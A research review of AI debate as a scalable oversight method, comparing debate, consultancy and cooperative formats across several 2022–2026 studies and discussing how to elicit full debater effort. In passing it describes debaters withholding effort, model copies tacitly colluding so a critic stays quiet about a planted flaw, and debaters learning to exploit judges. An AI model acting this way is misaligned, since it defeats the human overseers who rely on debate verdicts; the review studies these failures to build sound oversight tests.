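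Elasky and colleagues tried five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge. The table compares debate with open consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself, according to a review of its written reasoning.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
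|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected correct answers about as often as before. A proposer's defence of its own answer tends to make the judge agree, whether or not the answer is right. The critic gives the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which a program fails. The two pairings with no clear gain may still have benefited slightly, since the experiment could reliably detect only gains of about three to five points or more.

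The gain from debate depends heavily on the consultancy baseline. For the first pairing in the table, macro-F1 was 0.69 after consultancy and 0.83 after debate. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example of its own. When Elasky and colleagues removed those instructions, the consultancy score rose to 0.77 and the gain fell to 7.3 points. When they instead used a judge as large as the debaters, it rose to 0.81 and the gain fell to 3.3 points. The score after debate stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout, so the gain shrank almost entirely because the judge did better without a critic.

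The paper also tested whether the judge was simply benefiting from a second model's work. On the code problems, a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate answer, replaced the critic. Compared with using a single consultant, this made no significant difference for the first pairing and lowered macro-F1 by 5.6 points for the weakest pairing.

### What the critic has to offer

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them.

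The first part requires the critic to check answers better than the particular judge it is paired with, not just better than it can produce them. The debating model met the weaker requirement in all five pairings, solving between 60% and 74% of the problems alone but reaching between 76% and 91% as a checker. That didn't predict which pairings would gain. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was hardly better than a judge who saw only the problem and the answer, or slightly worse, so it had nothing to add.

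The last columns of the table show the second part. The gpt-oss judge checked the answer in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after a debate. Once a critic had spoken, it mostly reported who had said what.

A tester can check the critic and the judge in advance on problems with known answers. Each labels the same set of proposed answers, and the tester compares their scores. The tester then reads some of the judge's reasoning to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims or repeats them.

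Five pairings suggest this rule but can't establish it. There are ten ways to pick three pairings out of five, so a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful ones highest one time in ten. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell which part matters. The three pairings that gained were also the most capable, which could explain the gains instead.

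The experiments also leave unclear what the judge contributes. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 came within three points of the critic's, so a tester who trusted the critic could have asked it for a verdict and skipped the judge. The judge is useful only if it would also catch a critic that was trying to mislead it, and these experiments included no such critic.

### Judges who already have an opinion

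In most of these experiments the judge starts out undecided. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied judges who start with a belief, about half of whom are wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. In one pair, the false claim is that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was about exploratory research, which someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably believe. The true claim is that the policy restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the claims in three short rounds, and each judge chose a claim before and after the debate.

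The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the basic debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it didn't change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). Debate therefore corrected mistaken people, but the verdicts were still poor. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. For a group that size, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The judges in the debate condition also started out less accurate than those in consultancy, so they had more room to improve.

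Confidence again predicted accuracy, though less well than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. Human judges who had read a debate on the claim were right 61.3% of the time. Those who gave a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they were only 27.6% of the judges.

The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed little or no clear change. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the larger models had probably been trained on the relevant facts, as Carro and colleagues note, so debate had little to add. Those models were still far more accurate than the human judges after the debates. On these questions, a tester would get more accurate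 verdicts from GPT-5.2 than from a member of the public, even though the public gained more from the debate.

Carro and colleagues then used the prompt to give half the model judges a true belief and the other half a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate seemed to reinforce the judge's initial belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given the false one. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the accuracy of misinformed judges rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. It's hard to know how well these numbers measure persuasion, because the prompt told the judge to answer from an assigned point of view but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept its belief may only have been following the first instruction.

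### Juries

Combining judges' verdicts should help if the judges make independent mistakes, but not if they all make the same ones. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right in 0.6^3 + 3 × 0.6^2 × 0.4, or about 65%, of cases.

Carro and colleagues found that voting did help people. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. They calculated these results by regrouping judgments they had already collected. They also had groups of two to four people discuss a debate for up to ten minutes, but this did not improve the members' accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

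Discussion made judges less accurate when they were copies of the same model. In each panel of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, two were primed with the same belief, either the true one or the false one. Forcing a panel to reach consensus lowered its accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Under that rule, 53.8% of the judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 5.1% of those in the majority. When consensus was optional, judges who alone held the true answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while judges who alone held the false answer switched to the true one only 17.7% of the time.

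Simple voting avoided this damage but did not significantly improve accuracy, which went from 50.5% to 53.8%. This may be due more to the experiment's design than to voting itself. The design gave half the panels a misinformed majority, and few of those judges changed their minds, so the vote could hardly end up far from 50%. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Panels of seven judges drawn from several models did better, with discussion raising their accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different demographic personas in their prompts, so either kind of variety could explain the result. Carro and colleagues didn't test a panel of different models that voted without discussion.

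### Letting the models agree

A debater has to keep defending its answer even after its opponent has shown that the answer is wrong. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument, looks for the crux (the premise or step that causes the disagreement), and then either keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns, and a weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the verdict.

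The comparison between the cooperative format and debate used 620 exam questions from three expert-level benchmarks, limited to questions that exactly one of the two models got right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. Their average accuracy was 62.1% with the cooperative format, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% with two separate consultants who never saw each other's arguments. On their own, the judges were right 19.6% of the time.

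The result is less impressive than it looks, because one model in each pair was usually stronger. Its first answer was right 64.6% of the time, so anyone who knew which model it was could have taken that answer and skipped the discussion. To control for this, Jiang and colleagues resampled the questions so that each model was right about half the time. The cooperative format still beat debate in 11 of 12 comparisons, averaging about 59% against 42%, so the discussion must have done more than let the stronger model win.

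The judge, GPT-4o-mini, however, contributed almost nothing. The two models nearly always ended up agreeing, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of those answers were wrong, so its false acceptance rate was close to 100%. The method is useful to someone who wants a better answer from two honest models, but as a test of whether an answer is right, it is little more than the models' own opinion. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models reason in good faith, and argue that a dishonest model would be as much of a problem in debate. But debate at least guarantees that one side is still objecting when the judge decides.

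The advantage also depended on the judge. For one pair of models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues compared judges of three strengths. The cooperative format beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge and trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. Seeing both sides helps a judge who can follow the argument, but one who can't does better when the models settle on an answer together. These differences are small and come from a single pair of models, so the pattern could easily change with others.

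### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Khan and colleagues' model judges started at 48% accuracy because they could not know the plot of an obscure story without reading it. Most of Carro and colleagues' larger models started at around 85% or higher. A debate could add 50 points in the first case and at most about 15 in the second.

The choice of questions also matters. Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which two strong models disagreed without being assigned sides, so the debater with the wrong answer could offer the reasoning that had misled it. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the experimenters assigned one debater an answer that it could often tell from the text was false. Developers also tune these models to be honest, which may make them worse at defending a falsehood. A judge will find it easier to spot a wrong answer when the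 debater is defending it reluctantly than when a knowledgeable debater has reached it by mistake.

Debate beat consultancy so consistently in Kenton and colleagues' assigned-side experiments partly because a coin flip chose the consultant's side, which put the consultant at a disadvantage. Elasky and colleagues removed that disadvantage and debate still beat consultancy in three pairings, so their result is more convincing.

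The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. In Jiang and colleagues' data, the same debate verdicts were almost 30 points more accurate than the judges' unaided answers and nearly 8 points less accurate than their verdicts with two separate consultants. Most of the 30-point gain came from having fewer options. The unaided judge had to choose among all the options on the exam, while the debate narrowed the choice to two answers, one of which was always right, so picking at random would have scored 50%.

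Prior beliefs account for some of the differences between human judges. Carro and colleagues' participants began below 50% accuracy and gained 16 points. Carro and colleagues report that Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also sorted judges by their beliefs in an earlier study, found smaller gains among people who started out more accurate.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large. This fits Kenton and colleagues' results, in which the weakest judge and the judge equal to the debaters both did worse after a debate than alone. It fits the results for human judges less well, since they were probably the furthest behind Claude Opus 4.5 on these topics and still gained from debate. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same debates to a judge as large as the debaters, the gain shrank, as the idea predicts for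 a narrow gap. Carro and colleagues didn't vary the gap directly, and they call their interpretation tentative.

The table shows the main results. The questions differ from study to study, so figures can be compared within a row but not between rows.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Judge | After debate | After consultancy | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues (2022) | Text | People | No significant gain | Not compared here | Not compared here |
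| Michael and colleagues (2023), human debaters | Text | People | 84% | 74% | Not compared here |
| Khan and colleagues | Text | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Text | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |
| Kenton and colleagues, three tasks | Text | Four models | Best of the three, except with the weakest judge | Below debate | Below debate for three of four judges |
| Kenton and colleagues, five text-only tasks | Skill | Four models | Above consultancy | Below debate | Below debate for one judge, above it for two |
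| Elasky and colleagues | Skill | Five models | Macro-F1 up 14 to 16 points in three pairings (7 in one of them with a simpler prompt), no gain in two | Baseline for the gains | Not compared here |
| Carro and colleagues | Background knowledge | People | 57.6% | 48.8% | 41.3% before debate, 51.3% before consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | Skill | Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.0% | 76.6% | 85.3% before debate, 84.4% before consultancy |
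| Jiang and colleagues | Skill | Two models | 49.2% (62.1% in the cooperative format) | 57.0% with two consultants | 19.6% |

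## How can testers get the debaters to argue at full strength?

A judge can weigh only the arguments the debaters make. If the debater with the true answer overlooks the decisive passage, or a critic misses the faulty step, even a careful judge can reach the wrong verdict. Training to convergence should prevent this, because a debater that keeps missing a winning argument can still gain by changing its strategy. In an inference-only debate, only the prompt pushes the models to win. In its post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the Google DeepMind team writes that even in theory a debate gives an accurate signal only if both models try as hard as they can to win.

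### What goes wrong

Khan and colleagues read every transcript from their main human study that led to a wrong verdict. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the true answer chose its quotations badly, often when the story contained a passage that would have settled the question. In 26%, that debater did not properly answer its opponent. In 25%, the judge misread the debate or missed key evidence. These figures overlap because one verdict could have several causes. Better debaters would still have helped more than better judges.

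A debater may also refuse to argue its side. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. Rewriting the prompts and giving the debater the most plausible wrong answer available both reduced the problem. Honesty training may partly explain these concessions. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating their study with models trained only to be helpful.

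Concessions make a debate test look more accurate than it is. If the debater with the wrong answer concedes in 20% of debates, and the judge is right in all of those and in 70% of the rest, the measured accuracy is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70, or 76%. On an open question, a debater concedes when it disbelieves its side, even though that side may be the true one. Reporting conceded debates separately is safer.

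Unequal skill causes a different problem. In a 2023 update on its debate research, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that gaps between the debaters' Elo ratings seriously affected the judge's accuracy. Suppose that holding the true answer is worth 100 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, the judge then picks the truth 64% of the time when the debaters are equally skilled. If one debater is 100 points stronger, the judge picks the truth 76% of the time when the stronger debater holds it and 50% of the time when the weaker one does. The average is 63%, almost the same as before, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will miss how much the reliability of a single verdict depends on which debater had the true answer.

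Using two copies of the same model removes most of this gap, but the format can still favour one side. The Google DeepMind team thinks its critic had a clear advantage over an identical proposer because the critic could read the solution first and tailor its attack.

Withheld effort, where a debater could make an argument but doesn't, is the hardest failure to detect. The debater is prompted to win, but its earlier training may have left it with other tendencies, such as avoiding certain subjects. It might also argue differently when it recognises a test. Copies of one model are likely to share such tendencies, so they can cooperate without exchanging any signal. If a proposer deliberately leaves a flaw in a program and the critic is the same model, the critic may keep quiet for the same reason the proposer left the flaw, and the judge would see an ordinary debate. A different model is less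 likely to share the tendency, but it may also be a weaker critic.

### Prompting and private reasoning

The easiest method is to improve the prompt. A debater's prompt usually contains the rules, the answer it must defend and the transcript so far. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. also let each debater reason before writing, and hid that reasoning from the opponent and the judge.

In an experiment by Arcadia Alignment, the researchers switched off Claude Sonnet 4.6's private reasoning to save money, and the critic started listing flaws before it had worked out whether they were real. It often raised a few objections and withdrew them before settling on an actual error. The researchers expect a judge to be very suspicious of the critic by then, even if the last objection is correct. Private reasoning lets a critic discard its false starts before presenting its argument, which also helps when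 a word limit keeps that argument short.

Adding sample debates to the prompt did little in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Eight examples raised Claude 2.1's rating slightly, but 32 examples made it lower than it was with no examples. Generating eight versions of each argument and keeping the best one worked far better than adding examples.

### Best-of-N and its limits

Debaters can use best-of-N in every round, writing several drafts and having a model choose which one goes into the transcript. Khan and colleagues used a scoring model that could not read the story, which put it in roughly the judge's position. It read each draft alongside a placeholder for the opponent's argument, and the draft's score was how far it moved the scoring model towards the debater's answer. Kenton and colleagues had the debating model itself pick the most persuasive of four drafts.

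Best-of-N changes what a model tends to write, and there is a limit on how much. Rank every argument the model might write by its score, and let u be the share of arguments that score lower. For a single draft, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N drafts ranks below u only if all N drafts do, which has probability u^N, so its density at u is N·u^(N−1). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one:

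```
KL = ∫ N·u^(N-1) · ln(N·u^(N-1)) du     (u from 0 to 1)
   = ln N - (N-1)/N
```

The result is exact if no two arguments have the same score, and an upper bound otherwise. It is 0.64 nats (units of natural logarithm) for four drafts and 1.84 nats for 16. Each further doubling of the number of drafts adds less than 0.7 nats, so larger changes in behaviour quickly require many more drafts.

The small drift is useful to a tester because the selected arguments are ones the model could have written anyway, so the debate still reflects the model as it is. But best-of-N often misses arguments that the model rarely writes. An argument that appears in 1% of drafts has about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in 16 drafts (1 − 0.99^16), and a 90% chance would take about 230 drafts. The scoring model must also give the argument a high score, and a scorer without access to the story may score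 a decisive quotation too low.

Best-of-N therefore helps mostly when a draft is weak by chance. If a model avoids an objection so consistently that it appears in only one of every 10,000 drafts, a set of 16 drafts will include it only about 0.16% of the time.

Khan and colleagues saw no further gain beyond 16 drafts with GPT-4-Turbo. But they also made the sampling more random for the 32-draft version, which may have spoiled some of its arguments, so it isn't clear that 16 is the limit. Judge accuracy was lower when the model that scored and selected the arguments had different preferences from the judge's. But a scorer that resembles the judge also makes it easier to select arguments that exploit the judge's errors.

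### Critique and refinement

A debater can also improve one draft instead of generating more. In Khan and colleagues' version, another model writes several critiques of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites the draft to address it. In principle, the debater can then produce arguments it would hardly ever write on the first attempt, because the critique gives it something new to work with.

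Having the model critique and rewrite a draft raised the debaters' ratings above those for a single draft, but by less than best-of-N did. Khan and colleagues also combined the two methods, using four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites. This takes 16 calls to the model, the same as best-of-16, and the combination was competitive but weaker. They suggest that models are better at recognising a good argument than at writing a critique that improves one.

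Length can make refinement look more effective than it is. In early trials, the rewritten arguments were often much longer, and the judge preferred longer arguments. When Khan and colleagues had debaters write 100, 200 or 300 words, GPT-4-Turbo rated the longer versions higher. The team therefore rejected any argument outside a fixed range of lengths. Without such a rule, a tester can't tell whether a debater's ratings rose because its arguments improved or because they got longer.

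### Searching ahead

A debater can also choose its move by working out how the opponent might reply, as a chess program does. The debaters in the 2018 proposal's handwritten-digit experiment chose their moves this way. Only the debaters could see the image. One named the correct digit and the other named a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value.

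The debaters chose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search and did no learning. This method simulates many continuations of a game and favours the moves that have turned out well. Each debater ran 10,000 simulations per move and consulted the actual judge at the end of each simulation. The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels.

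The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The honest debater didn't benefit from having only one alternative to beat, because the researchers played a separate game against each of the nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any one of them fooled the judge. The liar had to name its digit in advance in these games. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar instead, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

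This is good evidence that a weak judge can benefit from strong play on both sides even if nobody trains the debaters. But search is much easier here than in a written debate, because there are few possible moves and each one reveals something true. A debater arguing in English can choose from an enormous number of sentences, many of them false.

Arcadia Alignment applied a limited form of search to written debates. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and the judge scored every pair. The procedure first selects the most damaging critiques of each solution, then the solutions that hold up best against them. For example, if the strongest critique lowers the judge's score for solution A from 0.9 to 0.3 and for solution B from 0.7 to 0.6, ordinary best-of-N would choose A, but a search that looks one move ahead would choose B.

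The cost grows with every round. Adding 20 rebuttals to each critique brought the total to about 52,500 calls to the debating model, or roughly $500 per question. A tester who only wanted the best move would need fewer calls, because the large pool was used to estimate the effect of much smaller searches accurately. Allowing the proposer a rebuttal made the selected solutions more accurate on programming problems and grid puzzles but less accurate on formal proofs.

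### Training the debaters

Fine-tuning can lead a model to regularly make arguments it would otherwise almost never produce. The simplest form is imitation. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on transcripts of human debates, and its rating rose but stayed below Claude 2.0's. They had to shorten the stories to fit the model's context window, which may have limited the gain.

Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to argue for both answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't see. The debaters didn't see each other's arguments, and each was rewarded according to how strongly the judge favoured its side. Their ratings rose with training and with best-of-N, and using both raised them more than either alone, so even trained debaters could write better arguments than their first. Anthropic also trained the judge on questions with known answers. Over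 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a much smaller debater, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. It first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated a copy of itself. At each of its turns it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each, so two turns produced four finished debates. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the model's side, averaged over the debates that followed from that speech.

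Training then made the better speech of each pair more likely, by an amount that depended on the difference in reward:

```
target preference for speech 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(-7(r1 - r2)))
```

The target is about 67% if the speeches earned 0.7 and 0.6, and about 89% if they earned 0.9 and 0.6. The model therefore learned more from a speech that changed the judge's mind than from one that was only slightly better.

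Training raised the debater's average win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, became 4 percentage points more accurate at picking the true answer, although nobody had told the debaters which answers were true. Training consultants in the same way also made them more convincing, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

The trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story, which probably explains much of why they helped the judge. They don't seem to have become much better at refuting each other. Averaged over training, judges were 77% accurate after a debate and 75% accurate after reading two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. One-turn debates, which leave no room for rebuttals, worked as well as two-turn debates. Testers therefore have less reason to expect the same gain from training when the judge can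 already read everything.

### Whether stronger debaters produce better verdicts

A higher rating is useful to a tester only if it comes with more accurate verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of best-of-N and refinement. Each debater played four matches before a GPT-4-Turbo judge. Debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the true answer than for the false one, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. In further debates, each debater faced a copy of itself on new questions, and its rating correlated with the judge's accuracy.

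With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as best-of-N made them more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that their models were already good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, so selection improved the false arguments more. In a debate, the opponent also becomes stronger and can counter the improved false arguments.

The tournament doesn't isolate the effect of extra effort, because the ratings depended most on which language model a debater used. But a comparison limited to best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo showed the same trend. The ratings also only partly predicted how well human judges did. As expected, people did worse with two low-rated debaters than with the top one, but they did about equally well with each of the low-rated two, even though model judges had rated them 139 points apart.

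Other results show a weaker link between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. When Kenton and colleagues used the best of four drafts instead of a single draft, the debater's rating rose but the judge's accuracy did not rise significantly. On tasks with no hidden text, the advantage of the true answer showed no clear trend as debaters became stronger. Anthropic also found no strong effect of the debaters' overall strength on accuracy, even though it used hidden stories.

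Kenton and colleagues used fewer drafts than Khan and colleagues and chose between them differently, which could account for part of the difference. The tasks probably matter more, because a better debater can find a better quotation in a text the judge can't see but may have nothing new to offer a judge who sees everything. Stronger debaters seem to help most when they give the judge something to check, so testers can't assume that strengthening them will improve verdicts on a new kind of question.

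### Test models as they are, or train them first?

The Google DeepMind team prefers to train debaters before testing them. This approach depends on starting while the models are still too well aligned to collude, so that training can discourage collusion from the beginning. If the training works, the debaters in a later test will be used to looking for each other's mistakes, which testers can't assume of an untrained critic.

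Training the debaters before the test brings back some of the problems that testing alone avoids. The tester again has to ask whether training converged, whether the models avoided certain strategies during it, and whether they learned to exploit the judge, as the critics in the 2026 training runs did. Carro and colleagues, who reviewed those runs, call the exploitation of judges an open challenge. Training also takes more time and effort than a test. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, adding a critic increased the number of training steps before accuracy peaked and made the software more complex.

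Replacing the judge after training might help, but not reliably. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o judge their debaters, and the resulting win rates correlated at 0.98 with those from the judge used in training. For consultants, the correlation was only 0.51. This suggests that the debaters had learned to argue better in general, while the consultants had partly learned the weaknesses of one judge. But replacing the judge would not help if a debater had learned a trick that works on many judges.

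Whether to train the debaters also depends on the purpose of the test. A tester who only wants to know whether an answer is right can use any debaters that argue well enough, trained or not. But fine-tuning a model for debate changes it somewhat, which is a problem if the tester wants to know how the original model behaves. Outside testers may not be able to fine-tune the model at all, because developers often don't let them change its weights.

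The evidence favours starting without training when testers are checking answers from models that nobody suspects of holding back. Private reasoning and a moderate best-of-N take less compute than training, and Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary prompted critic was enough on most of its questions. If the models argue badly or refuse their sides, fine-tuning on transcripts of good debates is a reasonable next step, because imitation doesn't reward them for persuading a judge. The case for full debate training is stronger when testers suspect withheld effort, because no amount of sampling will reliably overcome it. But it may be too late to start training by then, since the models could cooperate during training as well.

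### Checks before relying on a verdict

Before its training runs, Anthropic checked that its debaters would argue for both answers and that their ratings rose steadily as the number of drafts increased. A tester can run the same checks on versions of one debater that use one, four and 16 drafts, all with the same word limit. If the rating is still rising at 16 drafts, the debater can argue better than it has so far. If the rating has levelled off, more drafts won't help, but another method might.

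A debater's rating can also rise because it is getting better at fooling the judge, so the tester should give each version separate ratings for arguing true and false answers. Suppose a debater starts with a 40-point advantage when it argues for the true answer. If 16 drafts add 80 points to its rating with the true answer and 30 with the false one, the advantage grows to 90 points and the judge's predicted accuracy rises from 56% to 63%. If the drafts instead add 30 points with the true answer and 80 with the false one, the advantage becomes a 10-point disadvantage and the predicted accuracy falls to 49%. The overall rating rises by about the same amount in both cases.

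Small gains in accuracy are hard to measure directly. With 400 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 4 percentage points on either side, which is as large as the gain Arnesen and colleagues found. Using the same questions for every version of the debater makes the comparison more precise.

Critics need a separate test, because a critic can win debates without finding the real flaw. The tester takes a set of correct solutions and changes one step in some of them so that the result is wrong. The critic reviews the whole set without knowing which solutions were altered. It should identify the altered steps and report no flaws in the other solutions. The second requirement is important because, as Elasky and colleagues note, critics in earlier studies that helped people find flaws in summaries and code could also report problems that weren't there.

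A critic that finds all of 20 planted errors might still miss about one in seven errors overall, since a critic with a true detection rate of 86% would find all 20 about 5% of the time. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. The tester should also include wrong answers that the debating model produced itself, because a copy of the model is more likely to have the same blind spot.

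The tester can check for tacit agreement by showing the critic the same flawed solution twice, presented once as the work of a copy of itself and once as the work of another model. If the critic objects less often to the copy's work, it is being lenient towards its own model. Anthropic also proposed a harsher test in 2023, in which the tester assumes that the models are already scheming and checks whether the debate still works. The tester can do this by instructing a proposer to hide a known flaw and a critic to help conceal it. If the judge and the other checks miss the flaw, debate can't be relied on against models that cooperate. Catching it is only mildly reassuring, because models that cooperate without being told to may be better at hiding flaws.

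## Can winning debates measure how able a model is?

A debate tournament ranks the models that take part. Cao and Zhao say their ranking can still measure reasoning when models have seen a benchmark's answers or score near full marks on it. The models' wins form a consistent order, so they measure something, but it could be skill at persuading a language model.

### From exam question to debate

Cao and Zhao drew their 50 questions at random from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and deleted the wrong options. One model defends the official answer and a challenger argues for an alternative of its own, so the challenger doesn't have to defend an obviously wrong option.

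The judge, GPT-4o in the main tournament, reads at least two rounds and then names a winner or asks for another round. If the judge has not named a winner after five rounds, the defender of the official answer wins. Under its prompt, the judge has to decide only which debater was more convincing and need not work out the correct answer.

The two models then swap roles. Eleven models form 55 pairs, which makes 55 × 50 × 2 = 5,500 debates, with each model taking part in 1,000.

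| Model | Accuracy alone | Debates won | Accuracy rank | Debate rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 718 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74% | 759 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 581 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 636 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 564 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 621 | 6 | 4 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 56% | 385 | 7 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 348 | 8 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48% | 263 | 9 | 10 |
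| Mixtral 8×7B | 38% | 395 | 10 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 230 | 11 | 11 |

The rule for undecided debates probably had little effect. Cao and Zhao report "over 11,000" rounds in total, and 5,500 debates of two rounds each would account for 11,000. If the total was below 12,000, at most 333 debates (6%) went to five rounds, since each of those adds three rounds. Every model also defended the official answer equally often.

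### What the debates add to an ordinary test

Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely the two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's two ranks:

```
ρ = 1 - 6·Σd² / (n(n² - 1))
  = 1 - 6·24 / (11·120)
  ≈ 0.89
```

The debate ranking therefore mostly matches the accuracy ranking, and the debates can add information only where the two differ. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranks two places higher in the debates than on accuracy, which Cao and Zhao attribute to better argumentation. But with 50 questions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 70% extends about 13 percentage points either way. GPT-4o answered six more questions correctly than Haiku, so the accuracy ranking could easily have these two models in the wrong order.

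Testing the same models on several hundred more questions would help explain why the accuracy and debate rankings differ. If the accuracy ranking moved towards the debate ranking, the debates had been measuring much the same ability with less noise, but if the differences remained, the debates were measuring something else. The debate ranking also has some small gaps, such as the 17 wins separating GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all 5,500 debates reuse the same 50 questions.

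Cao and Zhao put more weight on consistency. If model A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C, and they found only one marginal exception across the 55 pairs. This would mean a new model could be ranked by debating only a handful of well-chosen opponents. But consistency doesn't show what the ranking measures. A judge who always chose the longer argument would also rank the models consistently, but by the length of their arguments.

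A second tournament used 448 GPQA questions and five open models, and its ranking had no exceptions. Llama 4 Scout came first, winning 78% to 87% of its debates against each opponent, but it was also the judge. It may have been the best debater, though a preference for its own style can't be ruled out. In the main tournament, GPT-4o was also both judge and contestant, and it came fifth, two places below its accuracy rank, so there is no sign of strong self-preference there.

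The choice of rating system matters less than Cao and Zhao suggest. They reject Bradley-Terry ratings, which are fitted to all the results at once, because adding one model raised DeepSeek V3's rating from 1963 to 1981. But nearly every other model's rating rose by a similar amount, and only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. DeepSeek V3's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet shrank from 82 points to 77.

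### The model that had seen the answers

Cao and Zhao fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the 50 test questions to imitate contamination, the leaking of benchmark questions into training data. Its accuracy rose from 50% to 82%, higher than that of any model in the tournament. It won 46 of 100 debates against its original version and 16 of 100 against DeepSeek V3, compared with 17 for the original.

Cao and Zhao conclude that the fine-tuned model debated worse, but the differences are too small to show that. A model evenly matched with its opponent would win 46 or fewer of 100 debates about 24% of the time. They also report that, against DeepSeek V3, the model became substantially worse at challenging official answers, with its win rate falling from 12% to 6%. With 50 questions, that is a fall from six wins to three, while its wins as defender rose from 11 to 13.

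The results do support the weaker conclusion that memorising the answers gave the model little or no help in debates. The 95% interval around 46 wins runs from about 36 to 56. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same accuracy as the fine-tuned model and won 72% of its debates in the tournament, while the original Llama won 35%. If the fine-tuned model's new accuracy had come from real ability, it should have beaten its original version easily.

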